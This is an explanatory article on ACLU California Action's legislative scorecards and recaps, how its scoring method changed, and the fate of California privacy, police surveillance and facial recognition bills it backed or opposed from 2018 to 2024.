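# ACLU California Action's legislative recaps and scorecards on technology, privacy and AI bills

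## What ACLU California Action publishes and how its scorecards work

ACLU California Action is the lobbying organization of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Sacramento, California's capital. It was formed by the state's three ACLU affiliates, which cover Northern California, Southern California, and San Diego and Imperial Counties. It helps write bills, takes positions on hundreds of others each year, and reports on their outcomes, mainly through recaps and scorecards. A recap describes how the group's bills fared in a year, and may be a blog post, an email to members or an agenda updated with outcomes. A scorecard gives each legislator a percentage score for voting in line with the ACLU's positions.

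Bills on technology, privacy and artificial intelligence (AI) are a small part of ACLU California Action's recaps and scorecards. These documents are still the obvious place to look for a shift in the group's priorities from police surveillance toward automated decisions and children's online safety, though gaps in the series and repeated changes to the scoring method make such a shift harder to trace.

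### The organization and its part in a bill

The affiliates have run a joint legislative office since the mid-1960s, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU California Action* page. The office was previously called the ACLU of California Center for Advocacy and Policy, according to the same affiliate's *Legislation* page, and its older scorecards are labeled "ACLU of California". Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax records, lists the present organization as formed in 2020. Its first executive director, Carlos Marquez III, was still introducing it to members as "new" in October 2021.

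ACLU California Action is a 501(c)(4), a social welfare organization under the federal tax code. It can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, and its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. Its *About Us* page lists a director of legislative affairs, four legislative advocates and a legislative attorney among the staff. The group does not endorse candidates or give them money.

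Sponsoring a bill takes far more work than supporting one. Becca Cramer, legislative coordinator at the old Center, explained sponsorship in a post on the 2015 session. A sponsor usually helps draft the bill, most often with other advocacy groups, and a legislator, called the author, carries it. The sponsor also meets with legislators, testifies, recruits other supporters, and prepares fact sheets and sample letters. When the ACLU only supports or opposes a bill, it tells legislators its position in writing and in committee testimony.

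A California bill begins in either the 80-member Assembly or the 40-member Senate. A policy committee hears it first. If the bill costs the state money, it then goes to that house's Appropriations Committee, which can stop it, often by leaving it on a list called the suspense file. A bill that gets through committee goes to a vote of the full house and, if it passes, repeats the process in the other house. If the second house amends it, the first must vote again. The governor can then sign it, veto it, or let it become law by not acting before the deadline, as the Children's Advocacy Institute's *2025 Children’s Legislative Report Card* explains. Sessions last two years, so a bill that stalls in the first year may return in the second as a two-year bill. Legislators introduced 2,397 bills in 2025, and 917 of them, about 38 percent, reached Governor Gavin Newsom that year. He signed 794 and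 vetoed 123, according to Disability Rights California's *2025 End of Session Wrap Up*.

### The series and its gaps

The ACLU's recaps follow no fixed format, and two from before 2018 are fuller than most later ones. ACLU of Southern California (2014) reported positions on 142 bills and said the governor had signed 14 of the 19 bills it had played a major part in sending him. It also described the losses, including his veto of a bill to require a warrant for police drones. Cramer's post gave the status of all 16 bills that the ACLU sponsored in 2015. The only technology bill among them was SB 178, which required police to get a warrant for emails, texts and phone location data.

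The year-end recaps since 2018 amount to two emails. The ACLU of Northern California's *Thanks to you, CA continues to make progress* (2020) listed six new laws, none of them on technology, and said supporters had helped defeat a bill that would have expanded facial recognition. It also reported a veto and a police decertification bill that never got an Assembly vote. The ACLU of Northern California's *What we won in 2021* (2021) listed five wins, none of them on technology, and no defeats. Both emails asked for donations, and the second covered only "a few of the victories". An email that doesn't mention technology is therefore poor evidence that the group did no work on it that year.

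Three other documents describe what the group wanted but not the outcomes. ACLU of Southern California (2022) published that year's agenda of sponsored bills, and ACLU California Action (2025) issued a statement of priorities at a January press event. By 2026 the group's website had a "Bills Tracker" with a page for each bill, labeled with the ACLU's position and the bill's status. ACLU California Action's *Protect California Rights Act (SB 1105)* (2026), for example, is labeled "Sponsored" and "Introduced".

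Scorecards exist for every year from 2018 to 2023. The first two, the ACLU of California's *2018 California Legislative Scorecard* and *State Legislative Scorecard 2019*, appeared under the organization's old name. ACLU California Action (2021, 2022) announced the 2020 and 2021 editions in press releases. Davis Vanguard's news article *Low Marks from ACLU for GOP in Last Legislative Session* covers the 2022 edition. ACLU California Action's *2023 State Legislative Scorecard*, released in April 2024, reprints the overall scores of members then in office back to 2019. The table lists the editions alongside the recaps and agendas. Its second-to-last column gives the number of senators with perfect scores, which is relevant to how comparable the editions are.

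| Legislative year | Scorecard | Bills scored | Senators at 100% or more | Recap or agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Yes | 13 | 17 | Bill outcomes inside the scorecard |
| 2019 | Yes | 101 Assembly, 96 Senate | 4 | None found |
| 2020 | Yes | 188 Assembly, 173 Senate | 8 | October email |
| 2021 | Yes | 113 Assembly, 114 Senate | 4 | October email |
| 2022 | Yes | Sponsored bills, number not given | 12 | Agenda only |
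| 2023 | Yes | Sponsored bills, probably 11 Assembly and 4 Senate | 28 | None found |
| 2024 | None found | – | – | None found |
| 2025 | None found | – | – | January priorities only |
| 2026 | Not yet due | – | – | Bills Tracker |

The 2023 edition was probably the last. In August 2026, ACLU California Action's *About the Scorecard* page still described it as "newly released", and the group's regional *San Diego* page still showed 2023 scores. The menu on the group's 2026 bill pages lists no scorecard. Ballotpedia's *State legislative scorecards in California* lists an ACLU edition for 2023 and none for 2024 or 2025, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits every ACLU edition from 2018 to 2022.

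### How the scoring changed

The scorecards have treated missing votes the same way since 2018. They exclude absences confirmed by the official record. They count an abstention as a vote against the bill, because a bill needs yes votes from a majority of all members to pass (41 in the Assembly, 21 in the Senate). In 2018, for example, Senator De León voted with the ACLU on 11 of the 13 bills, abstained on one and had an excused absence for another. Only the absence was excluded, so he scored 11 out of 12, or 91.7%. The published method does not spell out how abstentions count on bills the ACLU opposed, where they ought to help a member's score.

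For its 2018 scorecard, the ACLU chose 13 bills, described each in a paragraph and printed every member's vote on each one, so readers could check the scores. Members earned one point for each vote in line with the ACLU's position. The same table included Governor Jerry Brown, who signed nine of the bills and vetoed four, for a score of 69.2%.

The 2019 edition was much bigger, covering 101 bills in the Assembly and 96 in the Senate. It sorted them into eight issues, with some bills counted under more than one, and gave each legislator a separate percentage for each issue. The ACLU of Southern California release put the total at "nearly 200 bills", which looks like the sum of the two house totals; if so, it counts twice any bill on which both houses voted. Privacy & Technology accounted for 11 of the Assembly bills and 4 of the Senate bills. The eight-page scorecard does not name the bills.

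In addition to the issue scores, the ACLU calculated an overall score and adjusted it "slightly upwards or downwards" for certain conduct. Legislators could gain points by voting with the ACLU on all its sponsored bills, on bills it opposed or on close votes, or by writing a bill it sponsored. They could lose points by writing a bill the ACLU opposed or by urging colleagues to vote against one it sponsored. The ACLU did not publish the size of these adjustments, which could raise a total above 100. The scorecard marked such totals with a plus sign.

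The press releases for the next two editions do not make clear how the group handled adjustments or what period each edition covers. The release for the 2020 edition refers to votes "during the 2019-2020 session". If the group scored both years of that session, that would explain why the bill totals are so much higher than in 2019. The following release refers to a "2020-2021 session", which does not match California's legislative calendar, so the wording may be imprecise.

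By the 2022 edition, the ACLU was calling legislators who scored 100% on its officially sponsored bills "champions", the Davis Vanguard reported. According to the 2023 edition's method section, all scores were based on officially sponsored bills, although the ACLU California Action press release used the slightly broader phrase "sponsored or prioritized". The 2023 edition also ranked champions by how many years they had scored 100%. Four legislators had done so five times: Senators Steven Bradford, Nancy Skinner and Scott Wiener, and Assemblymember Ash Kalra. The count starts in 2019 and excludes the 2018 scorecard.

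Because of these changes, comparing a legislator's scores across years is unreliable. Perfect scores were rare in the Senate when the ACLU scored about a hundred bills or more, and common when it scored a handful. Senator Melissa Hurtado went from 15% in 2022 to 75% in 2023, and Senator Steve Glazer from 44% to 100%. The simpler explanation is that the ACLU scored fewer and different bills in 2023, though both senators may have moved closer to its positions.

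### Wiener, Kalra and Wicks on privacy

Senator Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, is the clearest example of how a high overall score can hide a low score in one category. In 2019 he scored above 100% overall but 25% on Privacy & Technology, where he voted with the ACLU on one of four Senate bills. The 2023 edition lists him at 100% for each of the five years and does not show the 25%.

Wiener's other 2019 scores were 100% on five issues, 84% on economic justice and 75% on criminal justice. Weighting all eight by the number of bills in each gives about 87%. The adjustments must have added the rest of his overall score, which is a good deal more than "slightly" suggests. Three other senators, Jerry Hill, Mike McGuire and Richard Pan, had the same percentages as Wiener on all eight issues, but their overall scores were 94%, 94% and 90%. The bonus for things like writing a sponsored bill almost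 certainly separated Wiener, a champion, from these colleagues.

Two Assembly members who were also champions that year did better on the same issue. Kalra, of San Jose, scored 55%, which fits six votes out of 11. Buffy Wicks, of Oakland, scored 82%, or nine out of 11, the highest Privacy & Technology score in either house. She later missed the five-year list by one point because she scored 99% in 2021.

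| Legislator | 2019 overall | 2019 Privacy & Technology | Years at 100%, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener (Senate) | Over 100% | 25% | 5 |
| Kalra (Assembly) | Over 100% | 55% | 5 |
| Wicks (Assembly) | Over 100% | 82% | 4 |

Privacy scores are only roughly comparable across houses, because one vote was worth 25 points in the Senate and 9 in the Assembly, and the two lists of bills differed. Other senators also scored low on privacy. None scored above 75%, 17 of the 40 scored zero, and Brian Jones, a Republican with an overall score of 30%, had the same 25% as Wiener. Legislators who sided with the ACLU on policing, immigration and voting voted against its position on privacy bills, most of which were part of that year's fight over consumer data. Those votes had little effect on overall scores, because privacy bills were about a tenth of the bills scored in the Assembly and a twenty-fifth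 of those in the Senate. The 2023 edition has no issue scores.

### Votes that never happened

Counting only the final floor vote makes sense because every member of a house faces the same bills. But it means a committee can kill a bill without affecting anyone's score. Cramer's 2015 list includes four bills that stalled in committee. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held AB 818, on access to DNA evidence, and AB 619, on reporting police use of force, before either had a floor vote, so a scorecard for that year would have no votes to record on them. SB 322 and AB 813 each passed one house and stalled in a committee of the other, so the scorecard would include only one house's votes on those. Votes would likewise be missing for bills the ACLU succeeded in stopping, such as the 2020 facial recognition proposal and AB 1814, a later one that died in committee.

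Some other groups in Sacramento try to correct for this. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Children's Legislative Report Card* for 2024 covered 37 bills that reached both floors and added two that had died, one of them on the suspense file of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Planned Parenthood Affiliates of California (2024) counted whether a member had helped hold or delay its priority bills. Both approaches place some of the blame on the committee that made the decision, but they require judgment because it can be hard to tell which members were responsible.

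Because the 2023 scorecard counts only sponsored bills, a vote for a surveillance measure that the ACLU opposed no longer lowers a legislator's score, and readers cannot tell from the scores who resisted such measures. The scorecard also does not name or number its bills, but the scores suggest that there were about 11 in the Assembly and four in the Senate. Most Assembly scores are multiples of one eleventh (9%, 18%, 27% and so on), and most Senate scores are multiples of one quarter. The few exceptions, such as 33% for Senator Shannon Grove, would make sense if an absence had removed a bill from that member's total. With only four Senate bills, a single vote would again move a score by 25 points. It is impossible to tell from the scorecard whether any of the 15 or so bills concerned technology.

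The scorecards also dropped the governor's row. Newsom took office in January 2019, and the 2019 and 2023 scorecards rate only the Assembly and the Senate. The ACLU's announcements for 2020 and 2021 and the news account for 2022 mention only legislators, so it seems that no edition has ever scored him. The omission was a choice, since scoring a governor is not difficult. The ACLU scored Brown, and Sierra Club California (2024) included the governor in its report card on environmental bills. Assessing Newsom's record on the ACLU's technology bills therefore requires checking whether he signed or vetoed each one.

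## Police surveillance and consumer privacy bills, 2018 to 2022

### The 2018 bills

Five of the 13 bills on the 2018 scorecard dealt with technology, police equipment or personal data. Governor Brown signed four of them and vetoed the fifth. (Bills numbered AB began in the Assembly, and bills numbered SB in the Senate.)

The ACLU co-sponsored three of the five bills, according to Minsker (2018). That post, on the ACLU of Southern California's website, gives the outcome of each bill and is a fuller recap than the later emails. AB 748 requires police departments to release video within 45 days of a police shooting or other serious use of force. Minsker wrote that departments had bought body cameras to increase civilian oversight but that many refused to ever release the footage. SB 1194 bars hotels and bus companies from giving customers' information to immigration agents or others without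 a court order or warrant. It followed reports that Motel 6 locations in Washington state and around Phoenix had turned over guests' information.

The third bill, AB 3131, was the only one Brown vetoed. It would have required police agencies to hold public hearings before acquiring military equipment, publish rules for using it, and report where and why officers deployed it. According to Minsker, more than 600 police departments nationwide had received armored vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs.

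The ACLU supported the other two bills. SB 244 protects the personal information that immigrants provide to get driver's licenses, city identity cards and health care. SB 822 restored net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, after the Trump administration repealed the federal version.

Assembly Democrats were much more united on net neutrality than on military equipment. All of them voted for SB 822, the net neutrality bill, as did six Republicans, according to the vote tables in the ACLU of California's 2018 scorecard. On AB 3131, the military equipment bill, 11 Assembly Democrats voted no and two abstained.

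SB 1186, by Senator Jerry Hill, was the year's broadest police surveillance bill, but it was not on the scorecard. It would have required a public debate and a vote by local elected leaders before police acquired or used surveillance technology such as drones, license plate readers and social media monitoring software. Matt Cagle, an attorney with the ACLU of Northern California, argued that federal immigration authorities were exploiting local police databases, and that communities should decide whether to build them. Oakland and Davis had already adopted similar rules. The Assembly privacy committee passed SB 1186, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it. Minsker calls the ACLU a co-sponsor of most of the other bills she lists but not of this one, so the ACLU is more safely described as a supporter.

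### The 2019 fight over consumer privacy

In 2019 the ACLU was fighting businesses as well as police over privacy. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which Governor Jerry Brown had signed the year before, was due to take effect in January 2020. It gave Californians the right to see and delete personal information businesses had collected from them, and to opt out of its sale. Businesses needed permission before selling the data of children under 16. Legislators had passed the law as a compromise so that Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate magnate, would withdraw a ballot measure on the same subject.

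The ACLU wanted a stricter law. With the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, it co-sponsored AB 1760 by Assemblymember Wicks, known as Privacy for All. The staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1760 (Wicks)* (2019), describes four main changes:

- Businesses would have needed permission to share anyone's personal information, whatever the person's age and whether or not they received anything in return.
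- They could have collected and used only what was reasonably necessary for a service the consumer had requested, with exceptions for purposes such as security.
- They could no longer have offered discounts in exchange for data.
- District attorneys and city attorneys could have enforced the law alongside the state attorney general, and businesses would have lost their chance to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

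The ACLU of Northern California's *Strengthen Privacy & Corporate Accountability* page says the bill would also have let people sue companies. The April version that the committee analyzed added only public prosecutors to those who could sue.

Supporters argued that an opt-out law leaves consumers to track down every company that holds their data, which few people will do. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that people would grow numb to constant requests for permission, and that AB 1760 would replace a law that hadn't yet taken effect. Advertisers warned that free websites would have to start charging. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were also skeptical, writing that "the ink on the CCPA has not yet dried" and that the bill would undo an agreement members had negotiated in good faith. They pointed out that it would delay the CCPA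 by a year, giving Congress more time to override it. They also saw a free speech problem, because the bill would let a person demand the deletion of photographs that other people had posted.

AB 1760 came off the Privacy Committee's agenda in April 2019 because members would not support it, according to a press release from the ACLU of Southern California. That left only consumer privacy bills that technology companies were promoting. "Big tech has apparently privatized the Privacy Committee," said Jacob Snow, an ACLU attorney.

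AB 873, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, was the most important of the business-backed bills because it changed the definition of "personal information", on which every right in the CCPA depends. The original version removed information merely "capable of being associated with" a person from that definition, and made it easier for a business to treat data as anonymous. Irwin argued that the existing wording could force a store to search its security footage for a customer who asked for their data, according to the committee's analysis, *AB 873 (Irwin)* (2019). Malwarebytes' *Changing California’s privacy law* (2019) reported that the ACLU and other opponents said the bill would let businesses track and profile people freely as long as they left out names and similar identifiers.

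The Assembly passed a softened AB 873 on May 22, according to *Bills to Exclude Insurance Companies from the CCPA, Protect Loyalty Programs* (Hutnik and Schneider, 2019). The bill failed on a 3–3 vote in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, after Irwin refused amendments from the committee's chair, Hannah-Beth Jackson. Jackson called the CCPA "a pretty weak cup of tea" and said AB 873 would turn it into water, according to Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail*.

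The ACLU also opposed bills that would have created exemptions. AB 1416 would have exempted data that businesses gave to government programs or sold to detect fraud, even if the consumer had opted out of sales. Its author withdrew it before the July hearing. AB 981 would have exempted insurers, whose privacy duties would have come under a separate insurance law. It died in a Senate committee. SB 753, which also failed, would have exempted some targeted advertising.

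Retailers sponsored AB 846, a bill on customer loyalty programs, to protect their discounts, but Senate amendments limited the sale of loyalty program data. Industry groups then turned against the bill, and it did not advance, according to Consumer Reports' *Privacy groups praise CA legislators for upholding privacy law against industry pressure*.

Two of the opposed bills became law in weaker form. AB 25 took most data about employees and job applicants out of the CCPA. Amendments limited that exemption to one year and required employers to tell workers what they collected and why. AB 1564 let businesses drop the telephone line for privacy requests, but amendments limited this to companies that operate entirely online. By September no group opposed either bill, according to Consumer Reports, and Newsom signed both. According to IAPP's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Tracker* (2024),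 in 2020 he signed AB 1281, which would have extended the employee exemption until 2022 if voters rejected Proposition 24, that year's privacy ballot measure.

Kevin Baker, legislative director of the ACLU of Northern California, said that industry had "tried and failed" to weaken the CCPA's key protections. That is a fair account of the worst bills, but the ACLU had begun the year trying to strengthen the law, and that effort failed too.

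### Whether these bills explain Democrats' low scores

The 2019 scorecard does not name its Privacy & Technology bills, so any link to the CCPA amendments is an inference. That inference is fairly strong for the Assembly and much weaker for the Senate.

In the ACLU of California's table, only eight of the 61 Assembly Democrats scored 50% or more on the issue, and the median was 27%, or three votes out of 11. The Assembly passed six CCPA bills that the ACLU had opposed: AB 25, 846, 873, 981, 1416 and 1564. If the ACLU scored all six, a Democrat who voted for them could score at most 45%. If it left out AB 25 and AB 1564 because their final versions were unopposed, the maximum would be 64%. The CCPA bills could therefore account for four to six of the median Democrat's eight votes against the ACLU. At least one of the bills, AB 25, had support from both parties and first passed the Assembly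 77–0, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* page.

The CCPA bills that the ACLU most disliked died in the Senate before a floor vote. That helps explain why the scorecard covered only four privacy bills there, but not why eight Democratic senators scored zero on them. Either the ACLU counted bills such as AB 25 because it had opposed them earlier, or most of the four bills were not about the CCPA.

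AB 730, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, is a likely candidate. It restricted the use of deceptively altered video, audio or images of election candidates (deepfakes). The ACLU joined EFF and groups representing broadcasters, cable companies and news publishers in asking senators to vote no. They argued that the bill would make distributors police political speech without knowing whether the material was fake, according to EFF's *Senate Floor Alert AB 730 (Berman)* (2019).

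Berman argued in his office's *New Election Integrity Measure Signed into Law in Anticipation of 2020 Election* (2019) that voters have a right to know when someone has manipulated what they are seeing. Supporters of the bill also argued that the First Amendment does not protect knowing, defamatory lies about public figures. The Mercury News (2019) reported that Baker asked Newsom to veto the bill, predicting "voter confusion, malicious litigation, and repression of free speech". Newsom signed it on October 3.

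### Facial recognition in 2019 and 2020

Five days later Newsom signed AB 1215, an ACLU-sponsored bill that kept police from using body cameras to identify members of the public. Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, had also written AB 748, a complementary bill that made body camera footage available to the public as a check on police.

AB 1215 barred police from adding facial recognition or other biometric surveillance to body cameras, according to the ACLU of Southern California (2019). Symon (2019) explained in *RECAP* that it also barred them from running such software on footage from ordinary cameras. Without that second rule, a department could have recorded first and identified people later. The ban ran from January 2020 through 2022.

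To make its case, the ACLU ran a test in which facial recognition software wrongly matched 26 California legislators with mugshots. It published the results a few weeks before the Senate vote, according to the ACLU of San Diego & Imperial Counties (2019). The test was good publicity, but an argument based on errors loses force as the software improves. The ACLU of Northern California (2019) also argued that even more precise software would not remove the threat, because people should be able to walk down the street without the government tracking and recording where they go.

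The second argument also explains why the ACLU opposed AB 2261 in 2020. That bill would have allowed facial recognition and regulated it, whereas AB 1215 had banned one use outright. According to ACLU of Southern California's *All Legislation* page, the ACLU called face recognition "an inherently authoritarian technology" and said the bill would expand unchecked surveillance. A group worried mainly about accuracy might have seen the rules as an improvement. The page lists the bill as "Inactive", and it never reached Newsom.

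In its year-end email, the ACLU of Northern California presented this defeat as a victory, but in a single clause that omitted the bill's number and how it failed. The clause almost certainly refers to AB 2261.

The email did not mention the ACLU's other privacy work that year. The group had supported legislation to protect data in COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, according to the ACLU of Northern California. It had also opposed Proposition 24 because it considered the measure full of loopholes and thought it left people to protect themselves. Voters passed the measure in November, and the new California Privacy Protection Agency took over writing the state's privacy rules.

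### 2021 and 2022

The ACLU's positions on technology bills in these two years are much harder to document. The most important gap concerns AB 2273, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which Newsom signed on September 15, 2022. According to IAPP, the act set requirements for online services that children are likely to use and created a working group to recommend how businesses should carry them out. We found no ACLU statement or official analysis that gives the ACLU's position on the bill.

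It would be risky to guess the ACLU's position on AB 2273 from its 2019 record. That year it wanted stricter limits on companies' use of data, which might suggest support for the bill, but it also opposed AB 730 as a threat to online speech, which might suggest opposition.

IAPP lists a 2021 law that added genetic data to the state's data breach rules (AB 825) and a 2022 law that limited what companies supervising online exams can collect from students (SB 1172). The ACLU's position on each is also undocumented, as are any positions it took in 2021 and 2022 on bills about biometric or reproductive-health data.

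| Bill | Year | ACLU position | Governor's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 748, police video | 2018 | Co-sponsored | Signed (Brown) |
| AB 3131, military equipment | 2018 | Co-sponsored | Vetoed (Brown) |
| SB 1194, hotel and bus records | 2018 | Co-sponsored | Signed (Brown) |
| SB 244, immigrants' data | 2018 | Supported | Signed (Brown) |
| SB 822, net neutrality | 2018 | Supported | Signed (Brown) |
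| SB 1186, police surveillance technology | 2018 | Supported | Did not reach governor |
| AB 1760, Privacy for All | 2019 | Co-sponsored | Did not reach governor |
| AB 873, AB 981, AB 1416 and SB 753, CCPA limits | 2019 | Opposed | Did not reach governor |
| AB 846, loyalty programs | 2019 | Opposed before amendments | Did not reach governor |
| AB 25 and AB 1564, CCPA changes | 2019 | Opposed before amendments | Signed (Newsom) |
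| AB 730, election deepfakes | 2019 | Opposed | Signed (Newsom) |
| AB 1215, body camera facial recognition ban | 2019 | Sponsored | Signed (Newsom) |
| AB 2261, facial recognition rules | 2020 | Opposed | Did not reach governor |
| AB 2273, Age-Appropriate Design Code | 2022 | Not documented | Signed (Newsom) |

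## Facial recognition, location data and the first AI bills, 2023 and 2024

The ACLU's sponsored bills are easier to trace for 2023, when it published an agenda and later added outcomes. ACLU California Action's *2023 Legislative Agenda* (2023) lists 17 bills and constitutional amendments, two of them on technology. AB 1034, the only bill under "Technology and Civil Liberties", would have banned facial recognition on police body cameras. AB 793, listed under reproductive justice, would have stopped police from making companies name everyone who had been near an abortion clinic or had searched online for certain terms. ACLU California Action's *New Legislature, New Agenda* (2023), a March email to members, named both bills as priorities.

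The listed outcomes end partway through the two-year session, when AB 1034 was on the Senate floor and AB 793 was in a Senate committee. By then the Senate had passed four of the 17 measures, none of them on technology. The 2023 scorecard seems to have counted the same number of Senate bills, so senators' scores that year probably did not include a technology vote.

### AB 1034 and body cameras

AB 1215, the 2019 law that banned facial recognition on body cameras, expired on January 1, 2023. A bill to make it permanent, SB 1038, had already failed on the Senate floor. Committee staff who reviewed SB 1038 had found no evidence that the ban significantly hampered police, according to the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1814* (2024).

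AB 1034, by Assemblymember Lori Wilson, would have restored the ban. The bill first proposed a ban of about ten years, but amendments moved the end date up to January 1, 2027. Even so, the Assembly passed it with only the minimum 41 votes. Seventeen members voted no and 22 did not vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1034*. In September 2023 the bill went to the Senate's inactive file, a list of bills set aside before a floor vote.

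The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2024) shows that legislators deleted the bill's entire text on August 21, 2024, and substituted a labor law exemption for the construction industry. The new version became law under the old number. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists AB 1034 as enacted but still describes it as the body camera ban, which could mislead anyone checking outcomes. ACLU California Action's *The Freedom from Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* (2024) labels the bill "Dead", which is correct for the bill the ACLU sponsored.

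### AB 793 and reverse warrants

A reverse warrant starts without a suspect, unlike an ordinary search warrant, which concerns a person or place that police already have reason to suspect. Police ask a company to identify every device that was in an area at a certain time (a geofence warrant), or everyone who searched for a certain word or phrase (a keyword warrant).

Geofence warrants usually went to Google and worked in three steps, according to the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 793* (2023). Google first searched its location database and gave police anonymized data on all devices in the area. Police then chose some of those devices and asked for more data about them, including their movements outside the area. Finally, police asked for the names, phone numbers and email addresses of the users who still interested them.

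Google received 982 geofence warrants from US police in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020, Wong reported in the Los Angeles Times story *Calif. bill that would limit law enforcement’s use of ‘geofence warrants’ stalls*. California data showed only about 70 reverse warrants in 2022, but that was probably an undercount, according to Bloomberg Law.

Assemblymember Mia Bonta introduced AB 793, which the ACLU wrote and promoted with EFF and If/When/How, a reproductive rights legal group. California already barred technology companies from handing over data about abortion care, but police could get around that law by hiding the purpose of their request. ACLU of Northern California's *Stop Reverse Demand Warrants (AB 793)* gives the example of police asking for data on everyone near a grocery store that is next to a Planned Parenthood clinic. The sponsors mainly worried that officials in states that had banned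 abortion would use such requests to find people who traveled to California for one.

The original AB 793 would therefore have banned reverse demands for any purpose. It would have prohibited state and local agencies from making them, buying the data instead, or asking a federal agency to get it for them. It would also have prohibited California courts from enforcing them, including demands from other states. Judges would have had to exclude evidence that police obtained in violation of the law, and people whose data police had obtained could have sued for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater.

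Google and the trade association TechNet supported the bill. Police groups and prosecutors opposed it, arguing that some serious crimes would go unsolved. Both sides could cite *People v. Meza*, in which Los Angeles County detectives used a warrant for Google data to find two men who were later convicted of a 2019 murder. A state appeals court ruled that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment because it covered more than 20 acres and let police decide which users to identify. But the court upheld the convictions because police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

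In June 2023 Bonta agreed to limit the ban to demands connected with reproductive or gender-affirming care, but this did not satisfy the California District Attorneys Association. The proposed wording would have banned searches within one mile of a site offering "sensitive services" and within two miles of any airport, railway station or border crossing. The association said the ban would cover most of inhabited California, because the definition of such a site included pharmacies, school medical offices and even jails. The problem was real, because preventing the grocery store request required a ban that reached beyond clinics, and a ban that wide would also block many searches in murder and kidnapping cases.

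The bill also needed a two-thirds vote in each house, because Proposition 8, a 1982 ballot measure, requires one to exclude evidence that the federal constitution would allow. The Assembly had passed AB 793 by 54 to 15, with exactly the number of votes required. The Senate Public Safety Committee approved it 4–1 on June 27, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Three days later Bonta canceled its hearing in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and LegiScan's *CA AB793* shows no action after that. EFF's Hayley Tsukayama told Wong that the sponsors had needed more time to narrow the bill than the session allowed. They had a second year to try but did not advance it.

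### Ting's two facial recognition bills

In 2023, Assemblymember Phil Ting, who had written the expired ban on facial recognition in body cameras, proposed regulating the technology instead. His AB 642 would have let police use it when they had reasonable suspicion that someone had committed a felony. Departments would have had to adopt written policies, publish annual reports and use software evaluated by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Assemblymember Ting's office (2023). A match alone could not have justified an arrest or a warrant. But the bill did not limit the source of the unknown person's image, so police could have used facial recognition on body camera footage, which Ting's earlier law had prohibited.

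The ACLU opposed AB 642 and supported Wilson's ban. In a letter published by the ACLU of Northern California (2023), a coalition argued that standards for police would authorize mass surveillance and make it seem normal. Carmen-Nicole Cox, the ACLU's director of government affairs, testified that the bill was "not better than nothing", StateScoop reported. Ting replied that cities could still ban the technology, and that he had already used opponents' letters to add protections for immigrants and people seeking reproductive care. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill.

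Ting returned in 2024 with AB 1814, a much smaller bill. It had three main rules:

- Police could not treat a facial recognition match as their only grounds for an arrest or search, and judges could not issue a warrant on a match alone.
- Officers using a match had to examine it with care and consider that it might be wrong.
- A violation counted as false arrest, for which the person arrested could recover up to $25,000 plus attorney's fees.

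Ting called this "a modest step". He argued that the state had set no limits on police use of facial recognition since AB 1215 expired, and that California could not go another year without any. His new bill, AB 1814, also left cities free to ban police use of the technology. The California Police Chiefs Association supported the bill, saying that facial recognition had helped police identify a gunman who killed five newspaper employees in Maryland and another who murdered three LGBTQ people in Detroit. The Security Industry Association said that leading systems were more than 99% accurate overall and that claims of racial bias relied on outdated evidence.

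The ACLU's main objection was that police could easily meet the requirement for a second reason beyond the facial recognition match. *Once again, California refused to endorse face surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder, 2024) explains that police can put the matched person's photograph in a lineup with others who look similar, and a witness then picks it. This gives police a second piece of evidence, but one that results from the match. Cramer-Mowder wrote that almost all the known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition took place where police already had to follow the same rule. Lawyers for people who had been wrongly arrested testified against the bill.

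One of those arrested was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Detroit police arrested her for robbery and carjacking in 2023 after an automated search, and held her for 11 hours. The prosecutor dropped the case a month later. She was the sixth person known to have been falsely accused in this way, and all six were Black.

Legislative staff shared many of the ACLU's doubts about the safeguard. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1814* (2024), the constitution probably already prevented police from relying on a match alone, and it was unclear how much more evidence the bill would require. A match plus a slight resemblance to a witness's description might be enough. AB 1814 also dropped AB 642's reporting requirement. Police would not have had to log their searches or tell suspects about them, so few people would have known they had grounds to sue.

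The ACLU also claimed that AB 1814 would increase the use of facial recognition by giving it official approval. This is less certain, because police already faced few state restrictions and the Los Angeles Police Department had used the technology nearly 30,000 times from 2009 to 2020. Cramer-Mowder answered that facial recognition was in a legal grey area, and plausibly predicted that a law permitting it would encourage departments to use it more.

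She was also a little too definite in saying that the bill would let police build databases from driver's license photographs. The bill's definition of a photograph database included license photos and private collections, such as the one the company Clearview AI took from the internet, but it also preserved any existing legal limits on those databases.

Cramer-Mowder repeated the ACLU's 2019 argument that making facial recognition more accurate would not remove the threat, so better safeguards would not have changed the group's position. Ting considered a weak rule better than none, while the ACLU believed any law that permitted the technology would make a ban harder to win.

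The Assembly passed AB 1814 by 70 to 0 in May 2024. The bill had about a dozen opponents then, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. ACLU California Action (2024) sent a letter on behalf of 55 groups in June, and by August the ACLU was leading more than 70. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 15, according to CalMatters' *AB 1814*.

Cramer-Mowder wrote that California had rejected such a bill "for the third time in five years". The Assembly Appropriations Committee had held the other two, AB 2261 in 2020 and AB 642 in 2023. She took the three defeats as proof that Californians oppose any law allowing government facial recognition. The defeats are better evidence of the coalition's strength in the Appropriations committees, since the only floor vote on any of the three bills was unanimous in favor.

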